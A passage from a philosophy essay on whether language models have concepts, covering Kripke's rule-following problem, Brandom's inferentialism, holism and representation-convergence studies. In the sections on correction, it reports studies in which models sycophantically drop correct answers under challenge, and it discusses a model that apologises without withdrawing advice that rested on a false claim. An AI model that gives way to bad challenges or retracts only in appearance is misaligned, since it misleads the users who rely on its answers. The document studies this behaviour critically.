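A model with a firm connection to the postal system could still be wrong about it, as people often are. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. Mistakes are a problem for any theory on which a concept consists in a role. Suppose a tired clerk forgets to carry a digit and answers 115 when someone asks for 68 + 57. If the role of the clerk's concept PLUS includes everything the clerk is disposed to say, it includes 115, so the clerk has correctly applied a slightly different concept. If the role excludes mistakes, we need to know which answers are mistakes, and it is hard to see how we could know that without already knowing which concept the clerk has.

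Normative inferentialists respond that a role consists of rules about what one may or must infer. The clerk is subject to the rules for addition and has broken one. On this view, a language model could draw all the usual inferences about stamps and still lack the concept POSTAGE STAMP, because it might not be subject to any rules.

### Kripke's deviant addition

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a deviant operation, "quus":

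x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. When they work out 68 + 57 and say 125, a sceptic replies that this person has always meant quus by "plus", so they should have said 5. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes the sceptic wrong. They may remember learning to add by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but their past use of "count" fits a deviant rule too. Nor does it help that addition is simpler, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is.

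Kripke raises three objections to the natural answer, which is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. First, a person's dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as the clerk's. Third, dispositions concern what a person *will* say, whereas meaning addition by "plus" is supposed to settle what the person *should* say.

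The small network that learned addition modulo 113 shows how these replies differ. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a researcher can check them all, and its dispositions cover every case. But if it got one sum wrong, it would still compute some other function perfectly, and we would call the answer an error only because the researchers set it the task of adding. Knowing that the network works by adding angles doesn't completely solve the problem. Kripke observes that the parts of a machine built to add can break. Whether a given output is a breakdown or part of what the machine computes depends on what its designer intended. Nobody designed a language model's states for stamps with such an intention.

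### Learning to follow rules

If following a rule meant consulting it, nobody could learn a first language, because a beginner would already need concepts to understand the rules. Wilfrid Sellars responded to this regress in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) by arguing that behaviour can fit a pattern *because* of the pattern even if the agent has no idea of it. For example, a bee's dance directs other bees to nectar, and natural selection preserved the dance for that reason. Similarly, parents correct a child until the child says "red" of red things. The parents follow a rule about what to do, while the child only comes to satisfy a rule about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour in the same sense, and we don't blame it if it fails.

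Sellars thought that rules govern three kinds of transition:

- into language, as when someone sees a red stamp and says "That's red";
- within language, as when they go on to conclude that it is coloured;
- out of language, as when they say "I'll post this now" and post it.

A text-only model makes only the transitions within language, but Sellars would consider these important to meaning. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes him as saying that words describe objects, rather than "merely label" them, only because they locate the objects in a space of implications.

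Pretraining and human feedback look rather like a child's early lessons, since both shape behaviour to fit a pattern that the learner need not understand. But the child eventually comes to understand the rules as rules and can correct other people, including their parents.

### Commitment, entitlement and the parrot

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a theory of conversation. He holds in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018) that someone who makes a claim commits themselves to it and becomes responsible for it. Someone who says that a stamp is scarlet is also committed to its being red, whether or not they notice. They are entitled to the claim if, for instance, they looked at the stamp or heard about it from someone reliable. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

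Brandom can define entailment in terms of incompatibility: A entails B if everything incompatible with B is also incompatible with A. Anything that rules out the stamp's being red, such as its being green all over, also rules out its being scarlet, so "scarlet" entails "red". But "red" does not entail "scarlet", because the stamp's being crimson all over rules out its being scarlet but not its being red.

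Most everyday inferences can be good without being logically valid, but an extra premise can spoil them. A letter with a stamp will probably arrive, but not if it has no address. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) introduces the mathematics that Ulf Hlobil and Brandom developed for such reasoning. Having a concept therefore includes some sense of what would spoil the inferences one makes with it.

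Brandom's favourite contrast is with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it labels things without describing them, because it doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green. In the 2018 lectures Brandom adds more demanding levels. A thinker must be able to use RED in "if the stamp is red, it is for letters abroad" without claiming that the stamp is red. Beyond that, a thinker should see that "Ana admires Ana" and "Ben admires Ben" share a pattern that "Ana admires Ben" lacks.

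Critics of language models often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On Brandom's theory, a text-only model is closer to the opposite of a parrot. The parrot in his example responds to red things but infers nothing, while the model makes the inferences without ever seeing anything red. So the parrot example doesn't count against models, though the requirement that a speaker be responsible for its claims might.

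### Keeping score of a conversation

In Brandom's account, speakers keep score of one another, tracking what each is committed to and whether they are entitled to it. Suppose Ana, in Madrid, asks a language model about posting a gift to Oslo, and it tells her she won't need a customs form. When she asks why, it answers that Norway is in the European Union. She objects that Norway isn't a member, and the model apologises and agrees.

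| Point in the conversation | What the model is committed to | Whether it is entitled |
|---|---|---|
| After the advice | Ana needs no form | Yes by default, until someone has a reason to challenge it |
| After the explanation | Ana needs no form; Norway is in the EU; gifts sent within the EU need no form | Only if it is entitled to both of its reasons |
| After the apology | Ana needs no form; Norway is not in the EU; gifts sent within the EU need no form | Not to the advice, which has lost its support |

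By apologising, the model withdraws one sentence but not the advice based on it. To correct its mistake, it must also withdraw the advice or find another reason for it. If it ends by wishing Ana luck sending her parcel without a form, it has apologised without changing anything that mattered to her.

Ana also keeps two scores for the model. One records the commitments it would acknowledge, and the other records what follows from its claims together with facts that she accepts. When the model said that the gift was going to Norway, it was committed, on her second score, to the gift's leaving the EU, although it would have denied this. Brandom uses this difference between what speakers take themselves to be committed to and what they are really committed to to explain error. To be a full participant, the model would also have to keep score of Ana and notice if her claims conflicted.

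### Whether a model can be answerable

Sambrotta accepts that computers can draw conclusions and detect contradictions, but argues that this only describes their dispositions. On this view, roles depend on rules, and a speaker learns to follow rules through training in which other people hold the speaker to account. Holding someone to account requires rewards and punishments. Since machines can't suffer or enjoy anything, Sambrotta argues, we can't hold them to account, so current models don't use language or understand it. Sambrotta also criticizes scientific publishers, who have said that ChatGPT can contribute to research but can't be an author because it can't take responsibility. Sambrotta argues that a system that can't take responsibility also lacks the understanding that a contribution requires.

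It is doubtful that accountability requires the ability to suffer. Brandom imagines a community in which people must show a certain leaf to enter a hut. The others might beat someone who breaks the rule, but they might instead take away the offender's right to attend a festival, which changes what the offender is allowed to do. Similarly, Ana can stop accepting the model's word about customs, which reduces its entitlements whether or not it minds. People can also contradict themselves without feeling any shame about it.

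Sambrotta also uses Wittgenstein to argue against looking for rule-following inside the machine. If a system relied on an internal representation to apply a rule, it would need a further rule for applying the representation, and so on. This is a good objection to the idea that an inner formula could determine its own meaning, but a weaker reason to ignore internal states altogether. Sambrotta allows that once we have criteria for whether someone can read, we can use them to identify the brain processes that reading requires. Researchers could do the same with a model's activations if they first agreed on what counts as following a rule.

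Sambrotta's later argument, in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), doesn't depend on suffering. Sambrotta argues that anyone who credits models with understanding makes the mistake Brandom calls "regularism", which is equating a rule with a regularity. In Sambrotta's view, models learn statistical norms about which words go together, and feedback doesn't change that. When a chatbot gives reasons or retracts a claim, it simulates assertion. Sambrotta suggests calling the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack a speaker who undertakes the commitment. Sambrotta also rejects two milder descriptions. A chatbot doesn't assert things on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person answers for the content. A chatbot also isn't like a child who partly grasps the rules, because the rules it has learned are of another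 kind.

This last claim needs more support. The training objective concerns words, but it alone doesn't determine what a network has learned. A model might have to follow inferences about customs forms to predict the next word well. Sambrotta could reply that the model would still not be *bound* by those inferences, but then the objection is about the model's status, and the statistics are irrelevant to it.

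### Defences of models on inferentialist grounds

Brandom calls the ability to use concepts sapience, and distinguishes it from sentience, the conscious awareness that many animals have. His 2018 lectures mention the prospect of artificial sapience in computers that aren't sentient, so he doesn't rule it out from the start. Ryan Simonelli, whose *Sapience without sentience* (2026) Sambrotta cites, takes an inferentialist approach to language models on which sapience and sentience can occur separately. If that is right, facts about suffering can't settle whether a model has concepts. Sambrotta replies that models lack any normative standing, and that neither sapience nor sentience follows from output alone.

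In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories that explain meaning by truth or reference. They treat truth as a matter of consensus reached in conversation and feedback, and they count a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense. They argue that if every "Apples are red" in the training data were replaced with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would come to say the latter, because it has access to the facts only through people.

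The example is a problem for the consensus theory, which would count the claim about rainbow-coloured apples as correct if everyone involved rewarded it, even though apples would not have changed colour. Brandom tries to avoid this result by having scorekeepers distinguish what a speaker is committed to from what anyone takes the speaker to be committed to, so that a whole community can be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that Brandom's theory is about separate propositions while models compute with continuous vectors, and they leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning.

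More moderate defenders give models a limited place in the practice. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* that the philosopher Pete Wolfendale compares a model's output to a rumour. A rumour has no single author who means it, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace where it came from. Wolfendale thinks people differ from current models because others can ask people for reasons and reshape their views. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. When a model outputs the claim that Paris is the capital of France, the claim permits some inferences and blocks others, and the model adjusts when someone corrects it, but it does not treat the claim as its own commitment. Leighton considers this enough for participation in linguistic practice but not for responsibility.

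Leighton's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether models have concepts. Leighton asks what we need in order to explain how models help people coordinate and inquire, and a written map can help with both without having concepts. A model has more than a map does if it makes the adjustments itself, but whether that is enough for having a concept depends on where the model's norms come from.

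### Assessment by other people

Users might supply the norms. Ana holds the model to what it said, so its sentences have consequences in her conversation regardless of what happens inside the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) accepts that models produce moves on which people keep score, but denies that the models keep score themselves. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without holding the chatbots responsible, so we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. The paper favors broadening the notion.

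Assessment by others explains how an output can be correct or incorrect, but it isn't enough to show that the speaker has concepts. People also judge printed timetables correct or incorrect, and timetables have no concepts. Hlobil and Brandom's theory doesn't supply what is missing, because it describes which combinations of claims are out of bounds but leaves open who has to avoid them. A speaker has a concept only if the assessment affects what the speaker goes on to say or do.

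### Correction in training

Training makes such a difference. Arai and Tsugawa give the formula for training the reward model r, the network that learns to predict raters' rankings. When a rater prefers answer y_w to answer y_l for a prompt x, the reward model learns to score y_w higher by minimising

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where E is the average over comparisons and σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, then σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. When developers then train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

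This is a sanction in the sense that it changes what the model will do. But the formula contains only the difference between two scores, so training can reward an answer for being better than the alternative even if it is incorrect. If both answers wrongly say that Norway is in the EU, the rater still prefers one of them, perhaps because it is clearer, and the training rewards it. The ranking also applies to a whole answer, whereas Ana objects to the specific claim that must be withdrawn. The doubt about whether training rewards truth or the raters' beliefs is also an instance of Kripke's problem, because a finite set of rankings can fit both rules.

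Another difference, according to Sambrotta, is that an adult who corrects a child takes the child to have made a claim and to be obliged to adjust, while training only calibrates the model. However, Sellars's account suggests that this matters less at the beginning, when the child doesn't yet understand what a claim is. Arai and Tsugawa mention a version of training in which models rate other models' answers, with no person involved at that stage. That would resemble a community only if the rating models could themselves be wrong about the rules and accept correction, and a system can produce scores without meeting those conditions.

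### The model's own acceptance of correction

The best candidate for answering to norms is therefore how the model treats its own claims. A system that withdrew a claim when it lost its reason for it, defended the claim against bad challenges, and held others to the same standard would be doing much of what Sellars's child learns to do. A model's weights normally don't change during a conversation, but attention gives it access to everything it has said so far, so it could keep track of commitments within the conversation.

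In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged each answer. They argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The models accepted the challenge in 58.2 per cent of cases, changing to a right answer in 43.5 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. Challenges with citations most often led models to abandon right answers. After giving way, models kept their new position through later challenges 78.5 per cent of the time.

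Fanous and colleagues call all of these changes sycophancy, but a good scorekeeper *should* accept a correct objection. The model needs to distinguish good challenges from bad ones, and the overall rates don't measure whether it does, because they also depend on how many first answers were wrong. If 80 of 100 first answers are wrong, a model that accepts every challenge makes 80 changes for the better and 20 for the worse, so it appears to tell good challenges from bad ones even though it doesn't. Giving way to a citation isn't always a failure either, since a reliable source can entitle a speaker to a claim. It is a failure if the source is invented or doesn't support the claim, and the model had the means to notice.

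Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with a mathematical standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview a question, then advice for or against the answer, and varied whether the model could see its own first answer when it decided again. Suppose that a model is 70 per cent confident and an independent adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes's rule, agreement should raise its confidence to

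(0.7 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90,

and disagreement should lower it to

(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

Supporting advice should multiply the odds of an answer by 4, and opposing advice should divide them by 4. The models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. They were also more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they were shown that they had already given it.

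These results give a normative inferentialist evidence both for and against attributing concepts to language models. A model that keeps to a claim because it has already made it shows something like the effect of a commitment. But having made a claim is not a reason to believe it, nor is the mere fact that someone disagrees a reason to abandon it. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages don't show how often current models give way. The studies still show that a model's change of answer may have little to do with the reasons for changing it.

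Newer work has started to measure other parts of Brandom's theory. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes a score for how far the confidence of a text's wording exceeds its evidence, because readers will use an overconfident claim as a premise. The score measures the entitlement a text displays, and a leaflet could be scored in the same way. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a model plays a newcomer who must work out a hidden rule of conversation from how others behave. The model reports what each of them seems to believe the rule is, and whether they are teaching it or enforcing it by correcting people or refusing to engage. A model could do this well without accepting the rule, as an anthropologist could.

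In a test closer to Ana's conversation, a researcher would get a model to give several pieces of advice, only some of which depend on one claim. The researcher would then refute that claim and ask about all the advice. A scorekeeper should withdraw the advice that depended on the claim and keep the rest. If the researcher instead gave an equally forceful but bad argument against the claim, a scorekeeper should keep all the advice.

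Even perfect results would show only the model's dispositions, whereas for Brandom a commitment is a normative status. Someone who breaks a promise has still made it. Similarly, a model that fails to withdraw its advice might have a commitment that it is violating, and a model that always withdraws at the right moment might have no commitments at all. But with children, too, we have only behaviour and circumstances to go on, and we come to treat them as answerable for what they say. An objector who holds that no performance by a machine could be evidence of the same status has to name the relevant difference. Sambrotta proposes the history of training and the capacity to appreciate sanctions, but neither is obviously what makes a child's claim about a red stamp a claim about red.

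### Whether norms are something more

Some philosophers reply that rules are just dispositions of the right kind. Arai and Tsugawa cite Sapalski, who uses the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart's distinction between describing a practice from outside and from inside. An outside observer can describe a community's behaviour at traffic lights as a regularity, including its criticism of people who drive through a red light. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop. These are two descriptions of the same practice, so the practice needs no facts beyond natural ones.

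This makes the existence of norms less mysterious, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question, because the regularity that the outsider observes fits many rules. It also leaves open whether a language model has the inside point of view. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that it doesn't, on the grounds that chatbots adapt to what users say without reflecting on the norms that should guide them.

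Another reply replaces dispositions with functions that come from a history of selection, so that a state can be wrong without a community to judge it. Jaroslav Peregrin has tried to give inferentialism a basis in evolution. Arai and Tsugawa doubt that this can work for language models, which have no evolutionary history, but the models' training might serve as a history of selection instead.

A more direct reply is that the problem of error may not involve obligations at all. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2006 that if someone means addition by "plus", it follows that 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, but not that the person ought to give it, since they might have good reason to lie. Similarly, a thermometer's reading can be incorrect even though the thermometer has no obligation to be accurate. If so, Kripke's problem requires a standard that separates correct from incorrect uses of a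 concept, while Brandom's theory also requires the user to be responsible for meeting it.

The addition seems right for assertion, since someone who asserts something invites others to rely on it, but it is less clearly right for concepts. A thinker who privately concludes that a letter needs a stamp has used the concept POSTAGE STAMP, and whether the conclusion is correct depends on the postal rules, even if nobody asks the thinker to defend it. Brandom would say that such private thinking is possible only for someone who has learned to defend claims in public. That is a claim about how thinkers acquire concepts, and the need to explain mistakes isn't enough to support it. Without a further argument, a model's failure to take responsibility for its assertions doesn't show that it lacks the concepts it uses in them.

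## Whether a model and a person could share a concept

Even if a language model has concepts, they may differ from ours. Someone who has lived with a dog connects DOG with a wet smell, muddy floors and a pull on the lead. A model's state for "dog" is linked to breed standards, idioms and film plots, but not to any smell. If a concept's role determines its content, and the roles differ, the model seems to have a different concept that goes with the same word. But the same reasoning implies that a vet and a toddler have different concepts, and nobody wants to deny that both can think about dogs.

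### If every inference counts

Holism is the view that all of a state's connections help fix its content. Block (1998), in *Holism*, contrasts it with molecularism, the view that only a small fraction of those connections matter, and atomism, the view that none do. A molecularist might explain "bachelor" as "man who has never married" and ignore everything else people believe about bachelors.

Holism makes it hard to explain how anyone changes their mind. In Block's example, someone accepts the claim that the sculptor Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects it. They now infer different things from the sentence, so on a holist view the claim they reject is not quite the claim they used to accept. For similar reasons, no two people could strictly agree or disagree about anything.

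Fodor and Lepore explain in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* why a role theorist seems committed to holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on all of its inferential relations. If the meaning depends on at least some of these relations, and there is no principled way to separate those from the rest, then it depends on all of them. The obvious way to separate them is to distinguish analytic claims, which are true because of meaning alone ("dogs are animals"), from synthetic claims, which also depend on how the world is ("dogs are popular pets"). W. V. Quine argued that nobody can draw this distinction in a principled way, and many philosophers agree. A role theorist can therefore accept holism, defend the analytic/synthetic distinction against Quine, or give up the theory and say that "dog" means *dog* because of some direct connection with dogs.

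Block calls the argument for holism fallacious because the lack of a principled line between bald men and other men doesn't show that all men are bald. This is a good reply, and Fodor and Lepore themselves distrust slippery slopes. But it doesn't help us decide which inferences a model would have to share with us to have our concept DOG.

### The rattling snake

Fodor and Lepore also argue from compositionality, without relying on a slippery slope. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. It is the usual explanation of how people understand phrases they have never heard. Inferential roles don't seem to combine in this way. In Block's version of the argument, someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", but their reasons may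 have nothing to do with what they infer from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake" separately. If meanings are compositional and inferential roles aren't, then meanings can't be inferential roles.

Fodor and Lepore argue that Field's conditional probabilities have the same problem, and some invented numbers show why. Two hikers both believe that there are 1,000 snakes and 1,000 rattling things in the area, including 10 rattling snakes. Both believe that 9 of the snakes and 9 of the rattling things are dangerous. The first hiker thinks these are the same 9 rattling snakes. The second thinks that the dangerous snakes are all silent and the dangerous rattling things are all loose bridges. For both hikers,

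P(dangerous given snake) = P(dangerous given rattling) = 9/1,000 = 0.009.

But P(dangerous given rattling snake) is 9/10 for the first hiker and 0/10 for the second. No rule could produce both results from the probabilities for the two words, because those probabilities are the same for both hikers.

A role theorist could respond that only analytic inferences belong to meaning, because those are compositional. "Rattling snake" implies "animal" because "snake" does. Fodor and Lepore agree, but point out that this brings back the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. They think compositionality alone supports the inference from "rattling snake" to "snake", because the conclusion is part of the premise, but not the inference to "animal", which depends on what "snake" means.

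Block offers holists a different reply. The role of "snake" can include how the word is used with "rattling". We could even define a word's meaning as the set of all inferences to and from sentences that contain it. The inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" then belongs to the meanings of both words, and compositionality holds trivially. This suits a transformer quite well, since the activation for "snake" depends on the words before it and the weights can store facts about particular combinations. But on this definition, a hiker who learns that rattling snakes are harmless has changed the meaning of "rattling", even in "rattling window". A complete list of inferences also doesn't explain how anyone understands a new phrase. Block thinks psychologists of language should explain that.

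### Choosing the inferences that matter

Role theorists can count only some inferences without relying on analyticity. They could count the ones Peacocke calls primitively compelling, though this works much better for AND than for DOG. Block also mentions Paul Horwich's proposal to count the explanatorily basic regularities, which explain the rest of a word's use. For example, people may be ready to call anything a dog if it is the same kind of animal as the dogs they know. That would explain why they still call a silent dog a dog, and why they would give up "dogs bark" if they met enough silent ones. The readiness would then be part of the concept, and "dogs bark" would not.

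A basic inference of this sort can help fix a word's internal role without being analytic, or even valid. Block imagines a planet where water is rare and most of what the inhabitants call "liquid" is made of solid grains. "Water is a liquid" is false there, although they infer "liquid" from "water" just as we do.

On Horwich's proposal, a model could draw every inference about dogs that people draw and still have a different concept. Perhaps its inferences all depend on regularities in how people write, whereas ours depend on a readiness to track a kind of animal. The model's answers alone wouldn't reveal this difference. We would need research on the circuits that carry out its inferences to learn what produces those answers.

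David Lewis suggested relaxing the standard so that a state only has to fit *most* of a role. If the inferences A, B and C are central to "if", then a state could count as meaning "if" by supporting any two of them. This allows for some mistakes and disagreements. Block warns that it also makes several different states more likely to fit the same role, as "because" fits most of the role of AND.

Two-factor theorists can say that people's concepts can share a reference even when their roles differ. Fodor objected that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could surely mean what other people mean by "Water tastes great", even though her thoughts had none of the usual links to sight and sound. Block replies that her concept of water and other people's refer to the same stuff. This reply works for Keller, who drank water and felt it on her hands. It works for a text-only model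 only if the model's word "water" refers to water, so it depends on how the dispute about grounding is settled.

The internal factor may still differ for every thinker. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, argues that psychology could still be possible if it does. Block's example of a law that would still hold is that, for any goal and any action, someone who wants the goal and believes the action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. This can be true of everyone even if no two people have exactly the same goal, and it could be true of a model too.

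### Similarity of role

Harman and Block prefer to ask how similar two concepts are, rather than whether they are the same. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions of this similarity, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone could. They argue that if meanings match only roughly, compositionality also holds only roughly, and it is hard to see what that would mean. They ask whether "John loves Mary" could *sort of* express the proposition that John loves Mary. In later work they added that any two things are similar in some respect, so a theorist has to say which respects count.

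Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer with word vectors. On their view, a word's meaning depends on which other words are nearby, not on its exact position, so we can compare two vector spaces even if they have different numbers of dimensions. They made vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway and made them again. All the similarity scores for "know" changed slightly, though its nearest neighbours were the same and in the same order. But "glass" is rare in the novel, and its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". Even in a system where everything depends on everything else, then, a small change usually has small effects. This makes the complaint about changing one's mind much less serious.

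Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, turns the idea into a score. Researchers list how dissimilar each pair of items is in one system, make the same list for the other, and correlate the two. The first list might come from a person's ratings and the second from the angles between a model's activations. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, 0 means identical and the pairs are ranked from most to least similar.

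| Pair | Person | Rank | Model | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | 0.20 | 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, animal | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| dog, cat | 0.30 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| animal, stamp | 0.85 | 4 | 0.70 | 6 | 4 |
| dog, stamp | 0.90 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| cat, stamp | 0.95 | 6 | 0.65 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12. For n pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

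ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66.

A score of 1 would mean that the person and the model put all the pairs in the same order. The method can compare a person with a neural network because it doesn't need shared dimensions or a common scale.

Four words are far too few, however. Suppose we mistakenly match the person's "dog" with the model's "animal", and the person's "animal" with the model's "dog". The squared differences then add up to only 4, and the score rises to 0.89. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of items and check whether the correct matching scores higher than shuffled ones.

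Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, made such comparisons with Llama 3 70B. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the activation from which it predicted the word "moon". Similarities between these activations had a rank correlation of 0.776 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.464 for an older type of word vector. In another test, people had seen three pictures and chosen the odd one out. The choice based on the model's similarities matched theirs 52 per cent of the time, which is well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing but still far from reproducing people's judgements of similarity.

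Xu and colleagues also found that the model's similarity structure changed with its prompt. The structure it formed from one example in the prompt correlated at 0.80 with the structure it formed from 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation rose to 0.97. If strict holism is right, even a single model would have different concepts in different conversations.

### Whether separately trained systems converge

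If the structure of our concepts comes from the world, or from the way people talk about it, separately trained systems should arrive at similar structures. In 2016, Hamilton and colleagues rotated word spaces from different historical periods into alignment to track changes in meaning, such as the shift of "awful" from "awe-inspiring" to "very bad". A year later, Alexis Conneau and colleagues learned to translate words between languages by matching the shapes of two word spaces, without a dictionary.

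In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. They then counted how many of the ten pictures had captions on the second list. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

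In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items. With 1,024 items, the two models shared 13.5 per cent of their nearest neighbours, against about 1 per cent expected by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.8 per cent. A larger collection contains closer matches for each item, and the two models rank different ones as closest. For a picture of a car, the image model's nearest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement did not fall as the collection grew.

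Language models agree with one another much better than they do with image models. When six language models from different developers' families ordered captions within a single category, such as a breed of dog, the correlations between their orderings were 0.94 to 0.98. So two language models may well share a fine-grained concept DOG, while a language model and an image model share only a rough one. People learn from both words and sight, so it isn't obvious which kind of model their concepts should be closer to.

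Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also object on statistical grounds that larger models can look more alike just because their activations contain more numbers and because researchers report the best match among more layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions to measure how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates neighbour relations from exact distances.

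Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the dispute is partly about how strict the test should be. Two models can agree on neighbours while disagreeing on distances, and matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is much harder than matching ten out of 1,024. They also show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a real trend, so whether the overall structure converges remains an open question. Coarse agreement may be what matters for sharing concepts, since people can share the concept DOG while disagreeing about which two spaniels are most alike.

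According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Jha and colleagues converted one model's vectors into another's without any paired examples. If this works, the structures must be irregular enough to determine which point corresponds to which, unlike the structure of my four invented words above. Koepke and colleagues caution that results of this kind come from restricted settings. Even a perfect translation wouldn't settle what either model's states refer to, because Putnam's permutations could apply to both models at once. Landau and Keren similarly argue that convergence can't show what a state represents without a further account of what fixes its content.

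The newest result is closer to conceptual role. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks for the change in a model's activation that most increases its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's changes onto another's, including for words not used in the fitting. This held even between language models and image classifiers. The result shows that corresponding internal states have similar effects on output in different models, but not that the models make similar inferences.

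### Similarity is not inference

"Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same sentences, so their vectors are close together. But if the soup is hot, it isn't cold. Similarly, in Grindrod and colleagues' data, "must" is one of the nearest neighbours of "can" in vectors made from Wikipedia, with a similarity of 0.89, ahead of "might" at 0.84. Yet "you can send it by air" doesn't imply "you must send it by air".

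My invented table makes the problem worse. Imagine a system with exactly the same dissimilarities as the person, and so a perfect score of 1. It infers two words from each other if their dissimilarity is below 0.5, and otherwise infers that they exclude each other. There are 12 inferences to test, two for each pair. The system gets all six involving "stamp" right, and it correctly infers "animal" from "dog" and from "cat". But it also infers "dog" and "cat" from "animal", "cat" from "dog", and "dog" from "cat". All four mistakes concern words it places close together, and nobody would say that it had the concept DOG.

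The distance from "dog" to "animal" is the same as the distance from "animal" to "dog", but the inference holds only from "dog" to "animal". Distances also don't distinguish words that go together from words that exclude each other. And they relate only two items at a time, while many inferences need several premises.

This objection counts against measuring roles by similarity, but vectors could still have inferential roles. Attention uses different transformations of an activation for its query and its key, so the influence of "dog" on "animal" can differ from the influence of "animal" on "dog". Later layers can also pick out one direction in an activation and ignore the rest, so two vectors that are close overall might still differ in the respect that matters for an inference.

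Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and used a standard measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare the models' activations. Pairs of models that gave the same answer had less similar activations (0.906) than pairs that gave different answers (0.951). They also divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

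Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. The drop in similarity in the later layers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because those layers prepare the next token. Since their vocabularies differ, the models could diverge there even after identical reasoning. We should also be cautious about the measure, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored 0.612. A high score may therefore reflect how the networks are built, and a low one doesn't show that they have different concepts.

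### What a measure of inferential role would include

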